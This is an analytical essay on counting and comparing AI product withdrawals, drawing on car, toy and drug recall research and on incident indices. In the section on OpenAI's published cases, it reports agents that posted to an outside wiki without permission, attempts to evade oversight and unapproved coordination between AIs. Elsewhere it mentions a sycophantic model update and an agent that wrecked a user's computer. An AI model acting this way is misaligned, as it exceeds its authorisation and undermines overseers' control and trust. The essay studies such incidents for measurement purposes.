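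Vath (2017), in *Moore School research finds more severe product issues typically delay recalls*, reports a study by Satish Jayachandran and colleagues in which carmakers also took longer to recall vehicles with more severe problems, while more reputable brands acted faster. Jayachandran suggested that companies may not want to admit a serious fault and that serious faults may take more investigation. *Before It's Too Late* uses a mathematical model in which a profit-maximising manufacturer separately decides how hard to investigate a defect and when to recall the product.

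Drug researchers have measured the delay before an adverse reaction is reported separately from the delay between that report and withdrawal. *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* found a median of 10 years between a drug's launch and the first published report of an adverse reaction. For one group of eight drugs, the first report took a median of 5.5 years and the withdrawal came a median of one year after it, so most of the delay was spent waiting for someone to notice and publish the problem. Cloudflare's 13 days divide similarly, into about 12 days before Evron's report and less than a day after it.

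Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, found that the evidence for withdrawal consisted of anecdotal reports in 72% of cases. The date of the first such report is therefore worth recording for AI products too, even if the report is only a user's screenshot.

These studies have the same weakness as a list of withdrawals, because most of them start from products that companies recalled or withdrew. The 750-day average leaves out any toy that had a design flaw but was never recalled. The comparisons between groups may still hold, but only if the missing products don't differ too much from group to group.

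Some of the findings could be tested on AI withdrawals:

- **Severity.** A researcher could combine Mylius's severity ratings with removal dates and treat products that are still in use as censored. If AI companies behave like toy and car makers, severe defects will last longer.
- **Type of defect.** The closest equivalent to a design flaw is a behaviour that comes from training or from the plan for a feature, and the closest to a manufacturing fault is an error in the serving system. The few cases above don't follow the toy pattern. Meta and Google dropped badly planned image features within days, while Cloudflare's serving fault lasted almost two weeks. But the image features were also much easier for outsiders to judge, so the test has to compare defects of similar visibility.
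- **Prevention.** Comparing withdrawals before and after documented harm requires knowing when the developer became aware of the defect, which few companies disclose.
- **Experience.** Few AI companies have made enough withdrawals for a useful comparison between experienced and inexperienced ones.

Companies may also time their announcements by watching each other. Carlist.my's *Study Shows Manufacturers Delay Recalls Until They Can Do It Together* reports that 73% of 3,117 car recall announcements over 48 years came in clusters. Hagens Berman's *Auto News* identifies the research as *Hiding in the Herd*, by Kaitlin Wowak and colleagues, who argue that carmakers wait for a competitor to go first so that they attract less attention and their share price falls less. A researcher could look for clusters among AI withdrawals from their dates alone, but would first have to exclude withdrawals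 with a shared cause. If several hosting companies had suspended models in the same week because of the SGLang bug, the suspensions would form a cluster even if no company had waited for another.

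## Comparing companies and years

Exposure times describe withdrawals one at a time. Anyone with a list of withdrawals will also want to add them up, to see which company has the most and whether the total is rising. But each total depends on four numbers at once:

C = N × d × w × r

- C is the number of withdrawals on the list for one company and one year.
- N is the number of models, versions and features the company released.
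- d is the share of those releases that were defective.
- w is the share of defective releases that the company withdrew.
- r is the share of those withdrawals that outsiders recorded.

Only d measures the quality of the products. N depends on how often the company releases something new. The share withdrawn, w, depends on how hard the company looks for faults and how readily it acts on them. r depends on publicity and on the compiler's methods. Selection by visibility affects both w and r.

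All four numbers can change between years, as in this invented industry.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Releases (N) | 500 | 1,000 |
| Share defective (d) | 6% | 4% |
| Share of those withdrawn (w) | 50% | 60% |
| Share of withdrawals recorded (r) | 60% | 80% |
| Withdrawals on the list (C) | 9 | about 19 |

The count more than doubles, although the share of defective releases falls by a third.

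### Two companies with the same defects

A comparison between companies can even make the better one look worse. Suppose two companies each ship 100 updates in a year, each company has five defective updates, and outsiders record every withdrawal.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | 100 | 100 |
| Defective updates | 5 | 5 |
| Withdrawn | 4 | 1 |
| Defective updates left in use | 1 | 4 |

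Company A has four times as many entries on the list as Company B, but Company B has left four times as many defective updates in use. A high count is a bad sign if the company released many defective updates and a good sign if it withdrew a large share of them, and the list shows only the combined effect. A third company that released 20 defective updates and withdrew one in five would have four entries, the same as Company A.

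The difference could also be luck. If each of five withdrawals were independently and equally likely to come from either of two companies, the split would be at least as uneven as four to one 37.5% of the time.

Companies differ in how hard they look for failures in their models. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), an OpenAI blog post, explains that some failures appear only under the full range of real-world use, and describes using reasoning models to find them from the way users respond. A company that searches this way will probably find more defects than one that waits for complaints, and so have more to withdraw.

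### Recall research on quality and vigilance

Researchers who study product recalls face the same ambiguity. *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls* (2022) treats voluntary recalls as a measure of the safety failures a firm acknowledges in a period, rather than all the failures it has. It found that news coverage affects managers' recall decisions. Two companies with equally faulty products could therefore have different recall totals because one received more news coverage.

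*Newer consumer product industry CEOs more likely to issue recalls* describes a study of 25 years of recalls at publicly traded companies. Recently appointed chief executives were more likely to announce a safety recall than long-serving ones. This looks like a difference in willingness to act, because a new chief executive does not change the products already in people's homes. Such a difference would also fit the finding by Jayachandran and colleagues that more reputable car brands recalled faster. However, some boards in the CEO study may have replaced the chief executive because the products were bad.

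There is also evidence that recalls reflect quality. The FDA inspects drug and device factories on a two-year cycle and rates them. The Conversation's *Recalls of medical devices and drugs are up* describes a 2017 study in which these ratings predicted later recalls of products from the same factory, but only when the inspector had never been there before. This design is more informative than a count of recalls, because someone outside the company judged the factory before any recall. However, ratings from returning inspectors may be less reliable, because they may overlook problems or go easier on a factory they know.

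Recall counts therefore seem to reflect quality to some extent, but also management and publicity to a large extent. It is harder to say how much each contributes. In a separate review of the causes and consequences of recalls, Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) present their generalisations as groundwork for a meta-analysis, which would pool the earlier results.

### Candidate denominators

Dividing a count by the number of releases removes N but does not separate d, w and r. Even this division is difficult for AI because companies publish little of the necessary data.

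| Denominator | What is public | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | Changelogs from most large providers | Fair for launches, poor for changes in behaviour |
| Users | Occasional company announcements | Irregular dates; weekly and monthly figures don't match |
| Conversations | Daily ChatGPT messages from 2024; little for competitors | Weak for comparing companies |
| Vehicle miles | Company milestones and yearly industry estimates | Good enough for rough annual rates |

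Releases are the natural denominator for withdrawals, because a withdrawal is a decision about a release. Dividing by users instead favors large companies. A company with a billion users and ten withdrawals has 0.01 withdrawals per million users, while one with ten million users and a single withdrawal has 0.1. The larger company's rate is ten times lower even though it withdrew more products. User numbers are more useful for estimating how many people a defect reached.

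Even a basic user figure can depend on several assumptions. To estimate how many people in the United States used chatbots each week, Mengesha and colleagues started with ChatGPT's 140 million weekly users worldwide in January 2024. About 18% of them were in the US, and ChatGPT had about 75% of web traffic to the main AI services, so the estimate is 140 × 0.18 / 0.75 ≈ 34 million. The same approach gives 243 million for December 2025. Someone who uses two chatbots probably counts twice in that total.

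Driverless cars have better data. US companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA, and Mengesha and colleagues took their counts of 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025 directly from its records. For mileage, they combined an industry association's yearly estimates with Waymo's announcements that it had passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and 200 million in February 2026. They estimated that the whole industry drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Crashes nearly doubled, but the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles.

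The 2025 mileage is less certain than the crash count. To estimate the industry's miles from Waymo's, the researchers averaged two figures for Waymo's share, 49% of miles and 68% of crash reports. The share of crash reports is a poor guide to mileage, since the two shares match only if Waymo's cars crash as often per mile as everyone else's. Using 49% alone would give a 2025 rate of about 4.4 crashes per million miles, and using 68% alone would give about 7.5. Both are below the 2024 rate, so the choice of share doesn't change the finding that the rate fell.

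Dividing withdrawals by miles driven can mislead, because one software version can run on every car in a fleet. Doubling the fleet then doubles the miles without doubling the number of versions that might need withdrawing.

### Separating harm from usage

Mengesha and colleagues designed their method to find out whether AI systems are becoming more harmful or people are just using them more. An analyst first writes a question in the fixed format "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where the letters stand for the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and compares how much each grew. Exposure means the opportunity for harm, such as miles driven or conversations held.

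Each estimate receives one of four grades:

1. An authoritative source gives the number directly.
2. The analyst combines several partial sources.
3. Experts suggest a plausible range.
4. The analyst abstains, because the experts disagree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

The final result is only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates. An extra rule for counts taken from an incident database is to abstain if either period has fewer than three incidents that fully match the question.

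Their example about chatbots and self-harm shows the method's appeal and its dependence on company data. They estimated that US users had about 4 million conversations seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024, and 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot responded harmfully rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but the share fell from 60% to about 33%. After allowing for rough errors in each estimate, they calculated a 58.6% probability that harm per conversation had fallen while use grew.

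That fall comes entirely from OpenAI's tests of its own models. To estimate harm, the researchers multiplied the number of conversations by the share of undesired answers implied by OpenAI's figures: 60% until July 2025, then 20%, and 8% from October. If competitors' chatbots improved more slowly, the overall improvement was smaller than estimated. The AI Incident Database could not have resolved this, because it had only two full matches for 2024 and the minimum was three.

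The question format also works for withdrawals, as in "Among updates to general-purpose chatbots that companies released to the public, how many did the company withdraw each calendar year because of a defect?" A list of withdrawals gives a lower bound for the numerator and changelogs give a partial denominator, so the evidence would be second grade at best. If the list's only entry for 2024 were Google's pause of Gemini's pictures of people, the analyst would have to abstain, no matter how many withdrawals there were in 2025.

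Unlike a rise in harm per conversation, which is clearly bad, a rise in withdrawals per release may mean that companies have become more careful. A second question helps to test this explanation: "In each calendar year, what share of chatbot updates with a defect documented by outsiders did the company withdraw within 90 days?" The answer estimates w, at least for visible defects. If this share stays flat while withdrawals per release rise, greater willingness to withdraw is a less likely explanation, and the analyst can look at defects and recording instead.

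The method compares whole periods, so it can miss a problem that appears and disappears within a single period. For example, OpenAI released and reversed the sycophantic GPT-4o update within about five days.

### When a bias stays the same

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more trustworthy than totals because a stable bias cancels out. If a list records 20% of withdrawals every year and the true number doubles from 50 to 100, the list also doubles, from 10 entries to 20. But if the recorded share rises to 30% in the second year, the list grows to 30 entries and withdrawals appear to have tripled. The argument therefore holds only while people collect and count the data in the same way, and several changes have already interfered with that.

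First, the trackers' own rules can change the counts. Besides redefining a response, the AI Incident Database's October 2026 guide lets editors keep one record for a whole campaign and separate records for events within it, which can add entries. Atherton and McGregor warn that merging or renaming the records for companies can change totals even when there is no new incident. A researcher can reduce this problem by downloading one dated copy of the database and recoding the records from both years under the same rules.

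A change in who supplies the data is harder to correct for. In Verizon's annual reports on data breaches, breaches at large financial organisations fell from 117 to 50 between two consecutive years, while the total for the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues attributed the fall mostly to noise and to changes in which organisations contributed data, and declined to classify the trend in AI-enabled breaches.

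More reporters covering AI will find more withdrawals, which raises r. If AI companies respond to press coverage as makers of other products do, more coverage will also raise w. Correcting for the number of news articles would then remove a real increase in withdrawals along with the spurious one.

### OpenAI's published cases

New disclosures by companies cause the most abrupt breaks. On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI said in a post quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* that standards for sharing such incidents were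 overdue.

OpenAI published six reports on 16 September. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* describes a new framework that covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's page had 19 cases by 16 October. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later.

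A chart of these cases by publication date would jump in September, while a chart by date of occurrence would peak in early summer. Neither the jump nor the peak establishes that OpenAI's agents began to misbehave more then, since both depend on when the company looked for misbehavior and what it chose to publish. A competitor that published nothing would have no cases on either chart.

Future totals will be hard to compare with these. Forlini reports that OpenAI has extended its monitoring to all its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, which should uncover more cases. It has also blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, which should prevent some.

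The first six cases arose in training or evaluation, so they fail the availability test and do not count as withdrawals. But if a company began to announce every rollback, a list of withdrawals would show the same kind of jump. Openness can add entries even when nothing has gone wrong. The OECD monitor's entry *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) records the company's warning about future models as a hazard, while noting that no harm had occurred. Another entry, *OpenAI Uncovers and Controls Harmful 'Personas' in AI Models* (2025), covers safety research.

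A list's total for a past year can also rise, because outside compilers keep finding older cases. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, and METR adds more as it finds them.

### An insurance study's incident index

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, tries to compare the growth of incidents with the growth of usage. It divides each series of annual figures by its 2023 value, where one exists, and averages the results into two indices. The usage index combines user numbers for Gemini and ChatGPT, daily ChatGPT messages, the number of tokens processed, and business spending on AI models, which it counts twice.

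Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index rose to 3.77 times its starting value and the usage index rose to 19.26 times its own. Incidents relative to usage therefore fell to about 20% of the 2023 level. The researchers acknowledged the incident index's weaknesses and assessed each of its four parts.

| Series | Biases the researchers identified |
|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, generative AI only | Attention raises the count; growing underreporting lowers it and probably dominates |
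| OpenAI's moderation and child-safety reports | Better detection finds more; includes prevented harm and possible duplicates |
| Anthropic's account bans and child-safety reports | Better detection finds more; some data missing or estimated |
| Lawsuits over generative AI | Reflects lawyers' activity as well as harm; centred on the US |

They argue that the company figures overstate incidents by including prevented harm, so incidents per use may have fallen more than measured. Growing underreporting in the AI Incident Database makes the measured fall too large, because incidents appear to grow more slowly than they do. Without the database's figures, incidents per use fall only to 30.9% of their 2023 level.

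The researchers also recalculated the ratio leaving out each series in turn, and then each pair. It fell in 44 of the 45 versions, and the exception had very little data for 2023. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on one odd series, but it can't rule out a bias that several series share, such as companies becoming less willing to admit failures.

The choice of denominator also affects the comparison. Relative to business spending on AI, incidents in the AI Incident Database fell to 8.7% of their 2023 level by 2025. Relative to ChatGPT messages, OpenAI's moderation actions in 2025 were still at 87.5% of their 2024 level. The two figures cover different periods and count different events, but a reader who saw only one would get a very different impression from a reader who saw only the other.

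When OpenAI removed a feature for discoverable links, it took down the existing links in bulk. These takedowns made up over 80% of its own-initiative moderation actions in the 2024 data. Trout and colleagues excluded them because they would have far outnumbered all the other actions. Including them would have made a company's decision to drop a feature look like a huge wave of incidents.

### Incentives to hide a withdrawal

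Suppose newspapers began to rank AI companies by their number of withdrawals. Company A, with four, could match Company B's total of one by cutting its defective updates from five to about one, which would require much better engineering. It could also fix three of the four silently instead of withdrawing them, which would leave its users no worse protected but deprive everyone else of the information. It could leave three of them in use, exposing users to defects it already knows about. Or it could bundle several changes into one release, so that a single withdrawal covers them all.

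Companies already have reasons to avoid a public withdrawal. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2013), who studied 816 recalls from 2006 to 2010, describe recalls as material events for the firms and their main stakeholders. Reporting laws require companies to report only the most serious AI failures. Atherton and McGregor advise against presenting incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure and a clear account of what is missing from the data. They add that a company may have a high count because it sells many products or because editors tagged it too often.

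There is still a good case for publishing the counts. Customers and other developers can learn from the individual cases even if the totals mislead, and secrecy can fail, as it did with OpenAI's agents and the wiki. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that injuries at US mines fell after the law required operators to report safety data to investors. They also cite a study in which AI providers narrowed gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made those gaps public.

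In both examples, the companies could not withhold the figures, because the law required the mining records and outsiders carried out the audit. The examples therefore support compulsory or independent measurement more than they support a ranking based on voluntary announcements. However, compulsory disclosures can become less informative. Allmendinger and colleagues describe research on cybersecurity in which companies' risk disclosures were associated with later breaches, but the association weakened after US regulators issued guidance in 2011 that led companies to disclose such risks whatever their exposure.

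Companies can also get some credit for openness. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticised OpenAI's models as fundamentally misaligned but praised the company for pausing an internal deployment and describing the problem in detail. Investors may be more forgiving too, since one study cited by Allmendinger and colleagues found that share prices reacted less to AI incidents when the company had disclosed the risk beforehand.

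A fairer table would list each company's releases, known defects, withdrawals and exposure times. It would show that Company A withdrew four of its five defective updates and Company B one of its five. But if Company B had found only one of its defective updates, it could truthfully report that it had withdrawn every one it knew of. To prevent this, outsiders would have to test a random sample of each company's releases. The FDA study suggests rotating the testers.

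### What each use requires

Some uses of withdrawal records, such as tracing the cause of a single failure, require details of the case rather than rates. For failures of AI agents, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends keeping activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools the agent used. It gives the example of an agent with remote access to a user's computer that changed the system until the machine was unusable. A log of the agent's commands could help explain that failure.

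| Use | Data it needs | Do present withdrawal records supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding types of failure | Clear descriptions of varied defects | Yes, mainly for visible defects |
| Tracing the cause of one case | Logs and system details, or a full postmortem | Sometimes, as with OpenAI, Anthropic and Cloudflare |
| Following trends | Yearly releases, fixed counting rules and stable recording | Rarely, and usually with too few cases |
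| Ranking companies | Each company's releases, defects, search effort and disclosure habits | No |
| Estimating defect rates | Total releases and independent tests of a random sample | No |
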